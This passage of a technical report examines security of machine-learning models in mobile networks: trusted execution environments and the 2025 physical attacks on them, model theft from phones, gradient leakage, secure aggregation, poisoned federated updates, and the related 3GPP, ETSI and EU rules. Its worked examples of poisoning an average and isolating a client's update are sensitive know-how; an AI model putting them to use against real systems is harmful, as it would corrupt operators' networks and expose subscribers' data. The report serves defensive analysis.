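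Rounding is one reason weights are hard to recover from power measurements. In 16-bit arithmetic, the next number after 8 is 8.0078125, so adding either 0.001 or 0.003 to 8 gives 8, and the attacker can't tell which weight the chip used. Weights are easier to steal from memory. Power measurements reveal a model's design more readily than its weights, so the O-RAN Alliance's entry on working out layers from energy use remains a fair concern.

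### How trusted execution environments work

A trusted execution environment uses hardware to help protect a model in memory. The processor encrypts the protected area's memory with keys that the host's operating system never receives. This area can be a whole virtual machine, as in TDX, Intel's version for servers. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains how NVIDIA extends the protection to graphics processors (GPUs) by encrypting the links that connect them to each other and to the main processor.

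Encrypted memory is of little use if the vendor can't tell whether the model is going into a real protected area. The hardware proves this through attestation, which lets a vendor release a model's key only to software it has checked:

1. The processor starts the protected machine and computes a digest of the software it loads.
2. The vendor's key server sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
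3. The processor signs a report that contains the digest and the random number. Its signing key traces back to the chip's manufacturer. A GPU, if there is one, supplies its own report.
4. The key server checks the signatures and compares the digest with that of the approved AnLF.
5. If everything matches, the server encrypts the model's key so that only the protected machine can read it. The AnLF then decrypts the model inside.

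Such a key server would stop vendor C's falsely registered AnLF because the AnLF's software has the wrong digest. An intruder who takes over the host, or a neighbouring program that escapes its container, would find only encrypted weights.

Attestation verifies the software as it was at launch. If an intruder later exploits a flaw in the approved AnLF to take it over, they are inside the protected area and can read the weights. The hardware also doesn't hide the model's answers, so it has no effect on extraction.

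Open RAN specifications also include no concrete way to check that an application is still unaltered while it runs, according to Alimohammadi, Şahin and colleagues (2026) in *rApp/xApp Attestation*. In their prototype, the near-real-time RIC regularly requests a digest of an xApp's software and compares it with the approved value. If the check fails, the RIC can cut the xApp off or reduce its permissions. The method works in software because operators can't assume that all their servers have the same security hardware. It can expose tampering, but it doesn't encrypt memory, so it would not stop a thief from reading the model's weights.

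### Is the protection fast enough for radio control?

Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, compared the same server with the protection on and off. Well-configured language models lost about 1 to 3 per cent of their throughput on NVIDIA's B200 GPUs, while those run with standard software settings lost 30 to 40 per cent. On the older H100, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured losses of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent for two language models.

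Radio control depends more on delay than on throughput. *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (Habler, Bitton and colleagues, 2022) lists learning tasks that must finish within 10 milliseconds, in addition to the slower control loops of the two RICs.

When a GPU is protected, most of the added delay comes from sending it work. Each instruction to start a computation took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without. In a synthetic test with about 181 such instructions, protection lengthened a step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the software bundled the instructions into one package, the protected step took just under 2.6 milliseconds, 4 per cent more than the same bundled step without protection. A protected task with a 5-millisecond limit would therefore meet it only if the instructions were bundled.

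These delays don't matter for the cell-load model, which has 15 minutes between forecasts. Most xApps should also run fast enough if someone tunes the software. None of these studies tested radio models, so the fastest tasks, which run in the distributed unit, need their own measurements. Asad and Grunseid left out the time for attestation and startup, so an operator should complete both before an application joins a control loop. The check by Alimohammadi and colleagues took up to 40 milliseconds, which is too long for a 10-millisecond loop, so it has to run between decisions or alongside them.

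### The physical attacks of 2025

In 2025, researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham showed that an attacker with limited physical access to a server's motherboard could defeat these environments using a module costing less than 50 euros. The attack, called Battering RAM, worked on both Intel and AMD servers. KU Leuven gave data centre maintenance staff as an example of people who might have the necessary access.

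In *Poster: TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues attacked newer servers with equipment costing under $1,000. The attack required physical access to the server's memory and control of its operating system. They took the signing key for attestation reports from an Intel machine with fully trusted status, and could then forge reports for any computer. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while the workload ran without protection.

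The manufacturers do not promise that their products will stop such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out any fixes, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) treats physical attacks as out of scope. In a note on the related attacks, Intel (2025) recommends an integrity mode on its newer processors as additional protection against Battering RAM. It also says server owners can use certificates to show which machines they control.

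That last point matters because an attacker could buy a server, extract its key at home and use forged reports to pose as an approved AnLF, without going near the operator's equipment. A key server that accepts any genuine Intel machine would send the attacker the model. If the key server accepts only listed processors in known buildings, the attacker has to reach one of those processors. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services are introducing checks of this kind.

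Trusted execution environments are useful against remote intruders and other cloud tenants, who can't touch the hardware. They are much weaker against a technician who services the server, and weaker still at a base station in an unguarded roadside cabinet. Hiding a vendor's weights from the operator is hardest, because the operator owns the machine and can attack it for as long as it likes.

### Models on phones

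Phones are in the same position, and they have millions of owners. ETSI notes that a phone's model can come from the core or from an application server outside it. Sending an 8 MB model over the control plane would take 8,000 one-kilobyte messages per phone, but the user plane can easily carry a file that size. When the model travels over the user plane, the server should encrypt the connection all the way to the phone, and the phone should check the vendor's signature. A sensible design would send the model over the user plane and its digest and key over the control plane, which has its own protection.

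These measures stop outsiders from reading or replacing the model while it is being sent to the phone, but the protection ends when the phone decrypts it. *Tessera* (2026) tested whether a model could be stolen after that point on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer whose main processor and GPU share memory, used in robots and other devices. A user with administrator rights recovered every byte of three models' weights without exploiting any software flaw.

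Phone makers normally withhold administrator rights from owners, which stops most people from copying a model, but a thief needs only one phone. If the operator sends a model to five million phones and one owner in 100,000 can get past the restrictions, 50 people can copy it. *Tessera* proposes decrypting weights only inside the AI chip, so the shared memory never holds a readable copy. This would block the attack in the test, though it requires new hardware.

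Some models are split between the phone and the network. *Security and Privacy Implications of 3GPP AI/ML Services for 6G* (Sarikaya and Schott, 2025) describes one that handles channel reports, which phones send to the base station to show how well radio signals are getting through. An encoder on the phone compresses each report, and a decoder at the base station reconstructs it. The phone's owner never receives the decoder's weights, but could run the encoder on many measurements and train a new decoder to turn the compressed reports back into the originals. Splitting the model therefore protects the decoder's exact weights better than it protects the decoder's function. The paper also describes an alternative model that predicts the channel and runs entirely on the phone, which gives the owner access to the whole model.

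Once a phone's owner has the model file, the vendor can't take it back by setting an expiry date or withdrawing a key. The vendor can still give each phone's copy slightly different values for a few weights, so that a leaked file can be traced to the phone it came from. Thieves who compare several copies can find and obscure those differences. Signatures still protect other users, because an unmodified phone won't load a modified model.

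The owner can still alter the model on their own phone and send the network false results. A base station should check a phone's results against its own measurements where it can, and should never decide whether a cell sleeps based on one phone's report alone. Operators should also choose carefully which models they send to phones. A model that picks a radio beam is a reasonable candidate, but a detector that the network relies on to catch attacks is not, because anyone with a phone could use their copy to practise evading it.

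## What changes when several parties train a model together?

Federated learning lets several parties train a shared model without gathering all the data in one place. Each party keeps its own data and sends out only model updates or intermediate results. An operator might use it when a law or contract requires measurements to stay in one region, or when several operators want a better attack detector than any of them could train alone. However, the updates can reveal some of the data, and any participant can try to corrupt the model.

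### One round of horizontal federated learning

In horizontal federated learning, the parties hold the same kinds of measurements about different cells or users. 3GPP's *6.2C Federated Learning among Multiple NWDAFs* applies it to MTLFs in different areas. Suppose three MTLFs cover the operator's 1,000 cells: 600 in the north, 300 in the south and 100 on the coast. They act as clients, and a fourth MTLF acts as the server. A round goes roughly like this:

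1. The server sends the current load model to each client.
2. Each client trains the model on data from its own area.
3. Each client sends its new weights to the server.
4. The server combines them into a new global model.
5. The server can report the result to the AnLF that asked for the model, which decides whether it is good enough.
6. If training continues, the server sends the global model to the clients for the next round.

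According to ETSI's *5G System; Network Data Analytics signalling flows; Stage 3* (2026), training continues in rounds until, for example, it reaches a maximum number of rounds or the error falls below a threshold.

The usual way to combine the weights is an average in which clients with more data count for more. If client *k* has *n*ₖ training examples and returns weights *w*ₖ, and *n* is the total number of examples, the new global weights are

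*w* = Σₖ (*n*ₖ/*n*) *w*ₖ.

A single model weight might come back as 0.6 from the north, 0.5 from the south and 0.9 from the coast, where holiday traffic follows a different pattern. If each region counts in proportion to its examples, measured by number of cells, the average is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.6.

Federated learning doesn't necessarily save bandwidth. Sending the 8 MB model to three clients and back for 50 rounds moves 2.4 GB, while the whole year of load measurements is only 1.4 GB. Confidentiality would have to be the reason to use federated learning for this model.

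### Vertical federated learning

In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different data about the same users. For example, an operator knows a phone's signal strength and how busy its cell is, and a video company knows the resolution the customer chose and whether the video stalled. Together they could predict stalls better than either could alone. Release 19 allows vertical federated learning between NWDAFs and application functions (AFs), through which applications such as video services interact with the core network. An AF can be inside or outside the operator's network.

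The two sides must first identify the users they have in common, a step called sample alignment. Each then trains its own part of the model. In 3GPP's *TS 23.288* (2024), the clients send intermediate results to the server, which combines them and returns information such as gradients so each client can adjust its part.

Suppose the video company is the server. For one customer, the operator's part of the model gives a score of 0.4 and the company's part gives −1.2. The server adds them to get −0.8 and converts this to a probability that the video stalled, 1/(1 + e^0.8), or 31 per cent. With the usual error measure for yes-or-no questions, the gradient it returns is this probability minus the true label, which is 1 if the video stalled and 0 if it didn't. The gradient is therefore 0.31 − 1 = −0.69 if the video stalled and 0.31 if it didn't.

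The operator can therefore tell from the sign of each gradient whether that customer's video stalled, which the company may have wanted to keep private. For each customer, the company gets a score that depends on their signal and location. Sample alignment may also reveal to the company which of its customers use this operator. Cryptographic methods can hide the users that only one side has, but both sides normally learn which users they have in common.

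The finished model also stays split, with each client storing its own part. Every prediction needs a result from each client, so the operator can't use the model if the video company leaves. In a horizontal group, the remaining clients can still use the model after one leaves.

### Who may join a horizontal group

Annex X.9 of 3GPP's 5G security specification covers horizontal groups. In the January 2026 edition, 3GPP specifies this procedure:

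1. Each client registers with the NRF, giving its vendor, its ability to act as a client, and an interoperability indicator for each type of analytics. The server registers its vendor and its ability to act as a server.
2. The server asks the NRF which clients are available.
3. The server requests an access token, and may state the type of analytics.
4. The NRF checks the server's registration, and checks that the server's vendor is in the client's indicator for that type of analytics. If so, it issues the token.
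5. The server sends the client its request with the token.
6. The client verifies the token and accepts. It can apply stricter rules of its own.

A client can join the training only if the server selects it, so 3GPP treats that selection as implicit authorisation and requires no separate check. Every client then receives the global model without the vendor check that an AnLF faces when it requests a finished model. Once the server selects Vendor C's MTLF, that MTLF gets the model, so whoever configures the server should give it a list of acceptable clients.

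In step 1 of 3GPP's August 2023 draft, the NRF was supposed to compare the server's vendor with the client's indicator. But the server registered only its ability to act as a server, and the draft didn't state where the NRF would get the vendor's name. The current edition adds the vendor's name to the registration. The draft also left open whether the NRF should consider a server's service area and hours of availability, and the current procedure doesn't check either.

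3GPP's *Authorization of NWDAF MTLF to request FL process on behalf of AnLF* warned that federated learning could pass trained models to recipients outside the producer's control, and proposed a change to X.9. The current edition covers such requests under X.10, the procedure for delivering finished models.

### Who may join a vertical group

Vertical learning needed its own rules, which are in Annex X.12, because, as 3GPP noted, the Release 18 work had not covered learning between an NWDAF and an AF, which may be in different domains. The path depends on which party acts as the server and whether the AF is outside the network. If the AF is outside, messages pass through the Network Exposure Function (NEF).

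| Server | Client | Who requests the token | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NWDAF | Another NWDAF, or an AF inside the network | The server | The client |
| NWDAF | AF outside the network | The server | The NEF. The AF then applies its own policy. |
| AF inside the network | NWDAF only | The server | The client |
| AF outside the network | NWDAF only | The NEF, after checking whether the AF may look for clients | The client |

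The indicator lists vendors in horizontal learning, but in vertical learning it is more like a group name, and functions that share it can train together. 3GPP's network management data model does not allow an NWDAF without the indicator to take part. However, the NRF's check of the indicator is optional under X.12, so an operator should confirm that its NRF performs it.

The NEF's check depends on what the token contains. If an NWDAF has permission to train with a video company but uses the same token to approach a games company, the NEF can detect the mismatch only if the token names the AF. X.12 says only that the token "may" include this name. The same applies to the indicator. 3GPP's *Living document for AIML_CN_SEC* (2025), the April 2025 draft, didn't have the NEF compare indicators, and the current edition added that step. Operators should ask for tokens that always name the type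 of analytics, the indicator and the AF.

X.12 also bars the NEF from sending the internal identifiers of core functions outside the operator's domain. The NEF can replace subscribers' permanent identities with external ones. The video company still needs some stable identifier for each customer to match its records to the operator's.

3GPP's *TR 33.786* (2026), the draft study on AIMLE, also includes a proposal for authorising members of federated groups.

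### What nobody checks

Both annexes establish who is taking part, and the core's ordinary encryption protects the messages, but neither annex includes a check on the content of an update. A client with a valid token could pass every check while sending random numbers, weights trained on false data, or weights calculated to put 40 city-centre cells to sleep.

ETSI's procedure for running a group contains the closest thing to a content check. A client can report its status and how accurate the global model is on its data, and the server can drop clients or look for new ones between rounds. This helps when clients go offline, but it is less useful against a dishonest client, which can report a false accuracy.

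The annexes also do not limit what the server may learn from updates. TLS protects an update only in transit, so the server can read it.

### How updates reveal training data

In the simple load model from the previous section, an update can leak training data directly. The model's forecast is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *b*. If the forecast is off by *e* and training minimises *e*²/2, the gradient is *ex*₁, *ex*₂ and *ex*₃ for the three weights, and *e* for the constant *b*.

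Suppose a client takes one training step on one record, with loads of 40, 35 and 50 per cent and an error of −2. The gradient is (−80, −70, −100) for the weights and −2 for the constant. The server divides the first three numbers by the last and gets the loads, 40, 35 and 50. It can then compute the forecast and subtract the error to get the true load, which completes the record. If the client sends new weights instead of the gradient, the server can still use the old weights, which it knows, to work out the gradient up to a common factor. That factor cancels in the division.

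When the gradient is averaged over many records, the division gives a mixture of them. Some individual records can still be recovered from a neural network's gradients. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero for a record contributes nothing to the gradient for that record, so if a first-layer neuron is active for only one record in a batch, its gradient reveals that record exactly. A dishonest server can choose the global model's weights to make this happen more often.

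A server that can't solve for the records directly can search for them. It starts with random records, computes the update they would cause, and adjusts them until the result resembles the real update. Zhu, Liu and Han introduced this method in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019). *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) judges this kind of attack the most practical, even though it performs worse than other attacks. Attacks that manipulate the model are easier to detect, and those that use a generative model depend on many extra assumptions.

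The success of gradient inversion attacks depends heavily on the conditions. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) tested them on image models. When clients trained normally, the attacks succeeded only on networks that were shallow and wide, had connections that skip layers, and rescaled values before each activation. The attacks recovered something recognisable from a production-grade object detector only after the researchers modified its design and ran it in a mode that real training doesn't use. Many earlier demonstrations had relied on similarly favourable settings.

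Tables of numbers, such as network measurements, may be easier to recover than photographs. *TabLeak* (Vero, Balunović and colleagues, 2023) reconstructed large parts of tabular records with over 90 per cent accuracy from batches of 128. However, an attacker will find errors harder to spot in load values than in photographs, because a wrong value looks like any other number. *No More Guessing* (2026) addresses this with an attack whose results can be verified.

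Clients usually take many training steps before sending an update, which makes the search harder, although *NL-SME* (2025) is designed for that case. An MTLF that trains on millions of cell reports per round probably reveals few individual reports. A small client that trains a model of people's movements on data from a few hundred subscribers is much more exposed. Sweden's privacy authority reviewed one federated project and concluded that, under the project's conditions, the local weights might contain sensitive information that such attacks could expose.

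Updates can also leak information without revealing a whole record. *FLINT* (2026) describes earlier attacks that used them to infer whether a particular record was in the training data (membership inference), or to infer overall properties of a client's data. Inferring overall properties may matter more between competing operators, because a rival would gain little from knowing one cell's load on one day but might want to know how fast the other's network is filling up.

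*FLINT* describes how an observer can infer a model's architecture without seeing any updates. When clients train over a 5G connection, the base station sends scheduling messages that outsiders can decode, and the observer infers the architecture from these. Encryption doesn't prevent this attack, because the amount and timing of the traffic stay visible. The attack applies to phones and other wireless clients, not to MTLFs connected by cable.

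Differential privacy, described earlier, limits all of these leaks except the last, but makes the model less accurate. Another approach is to stop the server from seeing any single client's update.

### Secure aggregation

A server that averages clients' updates needs only their sum. Secure aggregation gives it the sum and hides the individual updates. Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 4, 7 and 1. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask: 5 for A and B, 2 for A and C, and 9 for B and C. In each pair, one client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts the mask from its own.

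| Client | Update | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | + 5 + 2 | 11 |
| B | 7 | − 5 + 9 | 11 |
| C | 1 | − 2 − 9 | −10 |
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The server gets 11, 11 and −10. They add up to 12, the correct sum, because every mask appears once with a plus and once with a minus. In a real system, the masks are random over a very large range and the sums wrap around like the hours on a clock, so a masked value alone reveals nothing. Before masking, clients scale their updates by the amount of data they have, which gives the weighted average. They also need new masks every round. If A used the same masks twice and sent 11 and then 13, the server would know that A's update had risen by 2.

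Masks cause trouble when a client drops out. If C agrees on masks and then loses its connection, the server gets 11 + 11 = 22 from A and B, although their true sum is 11. The extra 11 comes from C's two masks, 2 and 9, which A and B could reveal so that the server can subtract them. But if C was only slow and its −10 arrives later, the server can add 2 and 9 to it and read C's update, 1.

Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) solved this in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*. Each client adds another mask that it shares with nobody, then splits the secrets for all its masks into pieces and gives them to the other clients. Those clients help the server rebuild the shared masks of a client that dropped out, or the private mask of one that stayed. Honest clients never help rebuild both for the same client, so the server can't read an update that arrives late.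 With about a thousand clients and a million values of 16 bits each, the protocol sent 1.73 times as much data as unprotected updates, which would be a minor increase for the load model.

If A and B collude with the server, they can subtract their own updates, 4 and 7, from the sum of 12 to get C's update. No protocol that reveals the exact sum can prevent this, so the protection depends on how many clients in the group are honest. Under X.9, the server chooses the clients and there is no step for telling them who the others are, so a dishonest server could group one real client with several that it controls. Changes in membership also reveal information. If C leaves and the sum drops from 12 to 11, C's update was probably about 1, though the other updates will also have changed a little.

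A dishonest server may not need accomplices to isolate one client's update. In *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2022) had the server send different models to different clients. It sends clients A and B models prepared so that their updates are zero, and sends client C a normal one, so the sum equals C's update. Clients can detect this by comparing digests of the models they received, but they need a way to communicate that the server can't tamper with.

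3GPP requires secure aggregation in neither annex, so a vendor that wants it has to agree on a method with the other participants.

### Poisoned updates

A weighted average gives every client a great deal of power over the result. In the earlier round, the three clients returned 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 for one weight, which averaged to 0.6. Suppose an intruder controls the coastal client, which has a tenth of the cells, and wants the result to be 0.1. The intruder sends −4.1, because 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−4.1) = 0.1. This calculation requires only a rough idea of the other two values, and late in training they will be close to the value in the last global model, which the intruder has.

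A client can also skew the average by lying about how much data it has. 3GPP's *Model Evaluation Metrics Enhancement* lets an MTLF report the number of samples along with a model's accuracy. If the server weighted clients by such a number, and the coastal client claimed 9,000 cells instead of 100, its 0.9 would raise the average to 0.87.

Robust aggregation replaces the average with something that extreme values can't move far. The server treats each weight separately. The median is the middle value. The trimmed mean discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Suppose there are five clients of equal size, four of them honest:

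| Values for one weight | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean (one from each end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58, 0.60, 0.61, 0.63, −4.1 | −0.34 | 0.60 | 0.597 |
| 0.58, 0.60, 0.61, 0.63, 0.57 | 0.598 | 0.60 | 0.597 |

With either robust rule, sending −4.1 shifts the result no more than sending 0.57 would. A careful attacker can still get through by sending a value that looks honest, such as the 0.57 in the second row. This moves the trimmed mean less than 0.01 from the four honest clients' average of 0.605, but the attacker can push all two million weights in a harmful direction at once and repeat this every round. Attacks of this kind in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2020) substantially raised the error rates of models trained with rules that were supposed to resist them.

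In *Federated Learning for Malware Detection in IoT Devices*, Rey, Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues (2022) trained detectors on traffic from real household devices infected with malware. A single malicious client could seriously harm the shared model when the server combined the clients' updates by ordinary averaging. Other aggregation rules reduced the harm significantly but did not make the system fully robust.

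Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024) studied a case much closer to the load model in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction*. Their attacker adds fake base stations that send fabricated model parameters, and needs little knowledge of the rest of the system. On real traffic data, this attack did more damage than earlier ones. Their defence, which removes values outside a statistically chosen range for each weight, also did better than existing defences.

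*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) argues that the danger is exaggerated and that federated learning is highly robust in practice, even with simple defences. The argument assumes a huge number of phones, with an attacker controlling a tiny fraction of them. It therefore applies to a model that millions of subscribers train together, but not to an operator with five MTLFs, where one captured client is 20 per cent of the group.

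Robust rules can reduce accuracy even when nobody is attacking. The coastal client's 0.9 reflected real holiday traffic, but a median ignores it, so the global model will forecast badly on the coast every August. The operator can reduce this error by letting each area fine-tune the global model on its own data. In vertical learning, these rules don't work at all, because the clients' results describe different things, such as a signal-strength score and a video-resolution score, which have no meaningful median.

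### Hiding updates also hides the bad ones

The two defences conflict because a median needs the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. The median of 4, 7 and 1 is 4, but the median of the masked values 11, 11 and −10 is 11, which is meaningless. If A sends 400 instead of 4, the server gets a sum of 408, which shows that something is wrong but not which client caused it. The server could repeat the round without each client in turn, but comparing the sums would reveal roughly what each client had sent, which the masks were meant to hide.

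*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2023) adds cryptographic proofs to secure aggregation, so that clients can show that each update is below a size limit without revealing it. With a limit of 10, A can't send 400, but it can still send 10, which raises the average from 4 to 6. The limit therefore stops crude attacks such as the −4.1 above, but not a patient attacker who stays within the normal range. The proofs also take considerable computing for a large model.

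Another option is to apply the masks in small groups. Thirty clients could form ten groups of three, with the server learning one sum per group and taking the median of the ten. Four malicious clients can spoil at most four groups, so the median still holds, although a median of all thirty individual updates would withstand fourteen. Each client is also hidden among only three. Larger groups hide clients better but tolerate fewer attackers. This seems workable for thousands of phones, but nine MTLFs would make only three groups, and two malicious ones in different groups could control the result.

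The clients could also split each update between two servers. A would split its update of 4 into 9 for one server and −5 for the other, and neither number alone reveals the 4. The servers then compute a median together using cryptography that keeps the inputs hidden. This allows robust aggregation without exposing updates, as long as the servers don't collude. An operator and a vendor, or two rival operators, might be suitable hosts because neither wants the other to see its data. The method is slow because the servers have to compare hidden values for each of two million weights, but the delay is acceptable for a model that is retrained once a month.

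A trusted execution environment is simpler. The server runs inside the protected area, reads every update, applies the rule the parties agreed on, and releases only the result. Clients use attestation to check the server's software before they send anything. Aggregation has no tight time limit, so the delays the environment adds, which matter for radio control, are harmless here. The environment is vulnerable to physical attacks like those of 2025, so the machine should be in a building that none of the participants controls.

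Clients can instead add noise to their own updates before sending them to the server, as *Cellular Traffic Prediction via Byzantine-robust Asynchronous Federated Learning* proposes. The server can then compare individual updates. But the noise makes honest clients' updates differ more from each other, so poisoned updates are harder to detect, and with only a few clients the noise doesn't average out.

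Which of these protections is worth using depends on who distrusts whom. If one operator owns all the MTLFs and the server, it already owns the data, so it can skip the masks, use a robust rule and delete the updates after each round. If several operators or vendors are involved, the protected server is probably the best choice at present. Those who don't trust the hardware can use two servers instead.

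Most of these protections fail when only two parties train together. Each can subtract its own update from the sum to get the other's, and when the two updates conflict, taking the median can't show which one is wrong. Two operators therefore have to rely on noise, a protected server that releases only the final model, and a test set that both of them trust.

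## What do product tests, security codes and laws require?

Most of the protections described so far are optional for operators and vendors unless a contract, product test or law requires them. Several companies also share the work, so an asset can go unprotected because each expects another to protect it.

### Who is responsible for what

Ericsson assigns suppliers responsibility for the security and quality of their products, and operators responsibility for configuring the products and running them day to day. Governments set the rules and security objectives. Ericsson does not assign a separate role to the cloud host, whose servers may hold the decrypted weights.

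| Party | Its part in protecting the cell-load model | Main source of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Protects weights, hyperparameters and code during development, and fixes flaws | Contracts, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act |
| Operator | Protects its measurements, sets permissions, tests each model and monitors it in use | The EU's NIS2 directive, or the UK's telecoms security law |
| Cloud host | Keeps customers' programs apart, and guards the hardware | NIS2, and its contract with the operator |
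| Regulator | Inspects operators, products or both, and imposes fines | The law that set up its powers |

ETSI's European standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), assigns duties by activity instead. A "Developer" creates or adapts a model, a "System Operator" runs it, and a "Data Custodian" controls the data's permissions and integrity. One company can have several roles. If the operator retrains vendor A's load model on its own measurements, it has arguably adapted the model and become a Developer too. The contract should state who has the Developer's duties after each retraining.

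### What the NWDAF tests cover

ETSI's *5G; 5G Security Assurance Specification (SCAS); Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF)* (2024) is the European edition of TS 33.521, 3GPP's list of security tests for an NWDAF. Only one test case was written for the NWDAF in particular, and it concerns subscribers' privacy. By combining data from several sources, someone who is allowed to run analytics could learn things about a subscriber that they have no right to know. The test goes as follows:

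1. The tester reads the vendor's instructions for creating an account that can view analytics.
2. The tester creates the account and retrieves some results.
3. The product passes if the account does not reveal a subscriber's permanent identifier.

A screenshot can serve as evidence for the test. The test is meant to verify that no private information reaches anyone who isn't entitled to it, but the pass criterion is narrower. A record of an unnamed phone's movements would pass, even though it could identify the owner. A strict tester could go beyond the criterion, because the preparations include a list of private information based on local rules.

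For almost everything else, the specification refers to TS 33.117, 3GPP's general catalogue of tests for network products. The tests cover stored and transmitted data, logs of access to personal data, the operating system, open ports and known vulnerabilities. They also include fuzz testing, in which the tester sends malformed messages to see whether the product fails. The specification lists TCP, HTTP/2 and JSON as the protocols to test on the NWDAF's service interface.

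None of the NWDAF tests mentions stored models, training data or hyperparameters. The general tests may help a little. For instance, a check on who can read sensitive files would protect the weights if the vendor had classed them as sensitive. But an NWDAF could pass its one dedicated test with the load model unencrypted on disk and no record of who last changed a detector's threshold.

3GPP approved the first version in 2021 and had made only three changes by the 2024 edition. It clarified the privacy test, deleted a case about finding the network function that serves a phone, and added the interface for fuzz testing. It added no test for the model-sharing rules in Release 18 of its security specification.

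### How the tests fit into the GSMA's scheme

The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, runs the Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS), for which 3GPP writes the product tests. Auditors examine how a vendor develops its products and deals with flaws, and an accredited laboratory runs 3GPP's tests on a particular product. Operators can use the results when deciding what to buy. Vendors take part voluntarily unless a customer or national regulator insists.

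The audit could cover assets that the product tests miss, such as the weights, hyperparameters and training code on a vendor's development servers. An auditor who treats model training as part of product development would ask who can change these assets, but one who looks only at conventional software might not.

The laboratory's results apply to the version it tested. If an MTLF retrains the load model every month, it produces twelve models in the following year that the laboratory has not tested. A good result is therefore evidence about the software that stores and loads models, but not about whether any particular model is sound.

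### What the security codes ask for

Two documents from 2025 deal with AI assets more directly. The European standard EN 304 223 builds on the UK government's code of practice for AI and on guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends ten practices for protecting data. The US National Security Agency wrote it with other American agencies and with partners in Britain, Australia and New Zealand.

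| Asset | ETSI | NSA |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data | Prevent unauthorised access. Check and clean the data, and do so again when revising the model. Keep non-public training data in training and development environments only. | Choose reliable sources. Record where data came from in a signed ledger that nobody can rewrite. Compute digests and encrypt the data. Whoever revises the data signs the revision. |
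| Validation data | Not named, but the rule on sensitive data would cover them. | The same practices as for other data used in development. |
| Weights | Protect them proportionately if they could be confidential. Release digests of components given to others. Limit attacks through interfaces offered to outsiders. | Consider requiring model suppliers to certify that they used no data known to be compromised. |
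| Hyperparameters and thresholds | Not named. Assess the risk when adding or changing a setting. Keep a log of configuration changes (recommended only). Delete configuration details when retiring a model. | None of the ten practices deals with them. |
| Preprocessing code | Follow secure software supply-chain processes. | Store permanently altered data as a new entry, with a record of the change. |
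| Metadata and records | Keep an inventory, version control and an audit trail. | Keep the ledger of origins and changes. |

Hyperparameters get the weakest protection. ETSI's provision on logging configuration changes uses "should", so a company can comply with the standard without following it. The provision mainly concerns language-model prompts and applies to Developers, but an operator's own staff may set a detector's threshold. A separate provision requires System Operators to log system and user actions, which ought to record a change to the threshold, but the standard only recommends analysing those logs for signs of tampering.

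ETSI requires Developers to release digests so that others can verify a component's authenticity, but it does not require the digests to be signed, so an intruder who replaces a component could replace its digest too. NSA recommends digital signatures that would withstand a quantum computer for datasets, but not for models. An operator that wants signed models has to combine ETSI's rule with NSA's recommendation.

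ETSI's rule on interfaces applies to those a Developer offers to "external customers or collaborators", and it gives the example of limiting how often they can query the model. Such a limit would not have stopped the xApp in the experiment by Gajjar and colleagues, because it sent no queries.

Under one of NSA's practices, a system's output should generally have the same security classification as its input. If a mobile operator uses location traces to predict where subscribers will go next, it should therefore guard the predictions as closely as the traces. That is sensible, given how much such models can reveal, but it would stop the operator from sharing the predictions freely with other departments.

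Neither document is binding by itself. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages operators of critical infrastructure to use the American guidance. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting standards, but companies don't have to follow it. An operator can make the standard binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract. ETSI has a companion document on assessing compliance, so the contract can also specify what evidence of compliance the supplier must provide.

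### Which EU laws apply, and from when

The EU changed the timetable of its AI Act in July 2026 with an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The table shows the new dates, as listed by the law firm Cooley, and the dates for the two main cybersecurity laws. The latter come from the original laws, because the Omnibus did not amend them.

| Law | What it covers in a mobile network | Applies from |
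|---|---|---|
| NIS2 directive | Security duties of operators and cloud hosts | 18 October 2024, through national laws |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers' reports of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Security of hardware and software products | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act | High-risk AI in critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
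| AI Act | High-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

**The AI Act** has the most specific rules. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have appropriate measures against poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components, misleading inputs and attacks on confidentiality. However, most models in a mobile network probably don't count as high-risk.

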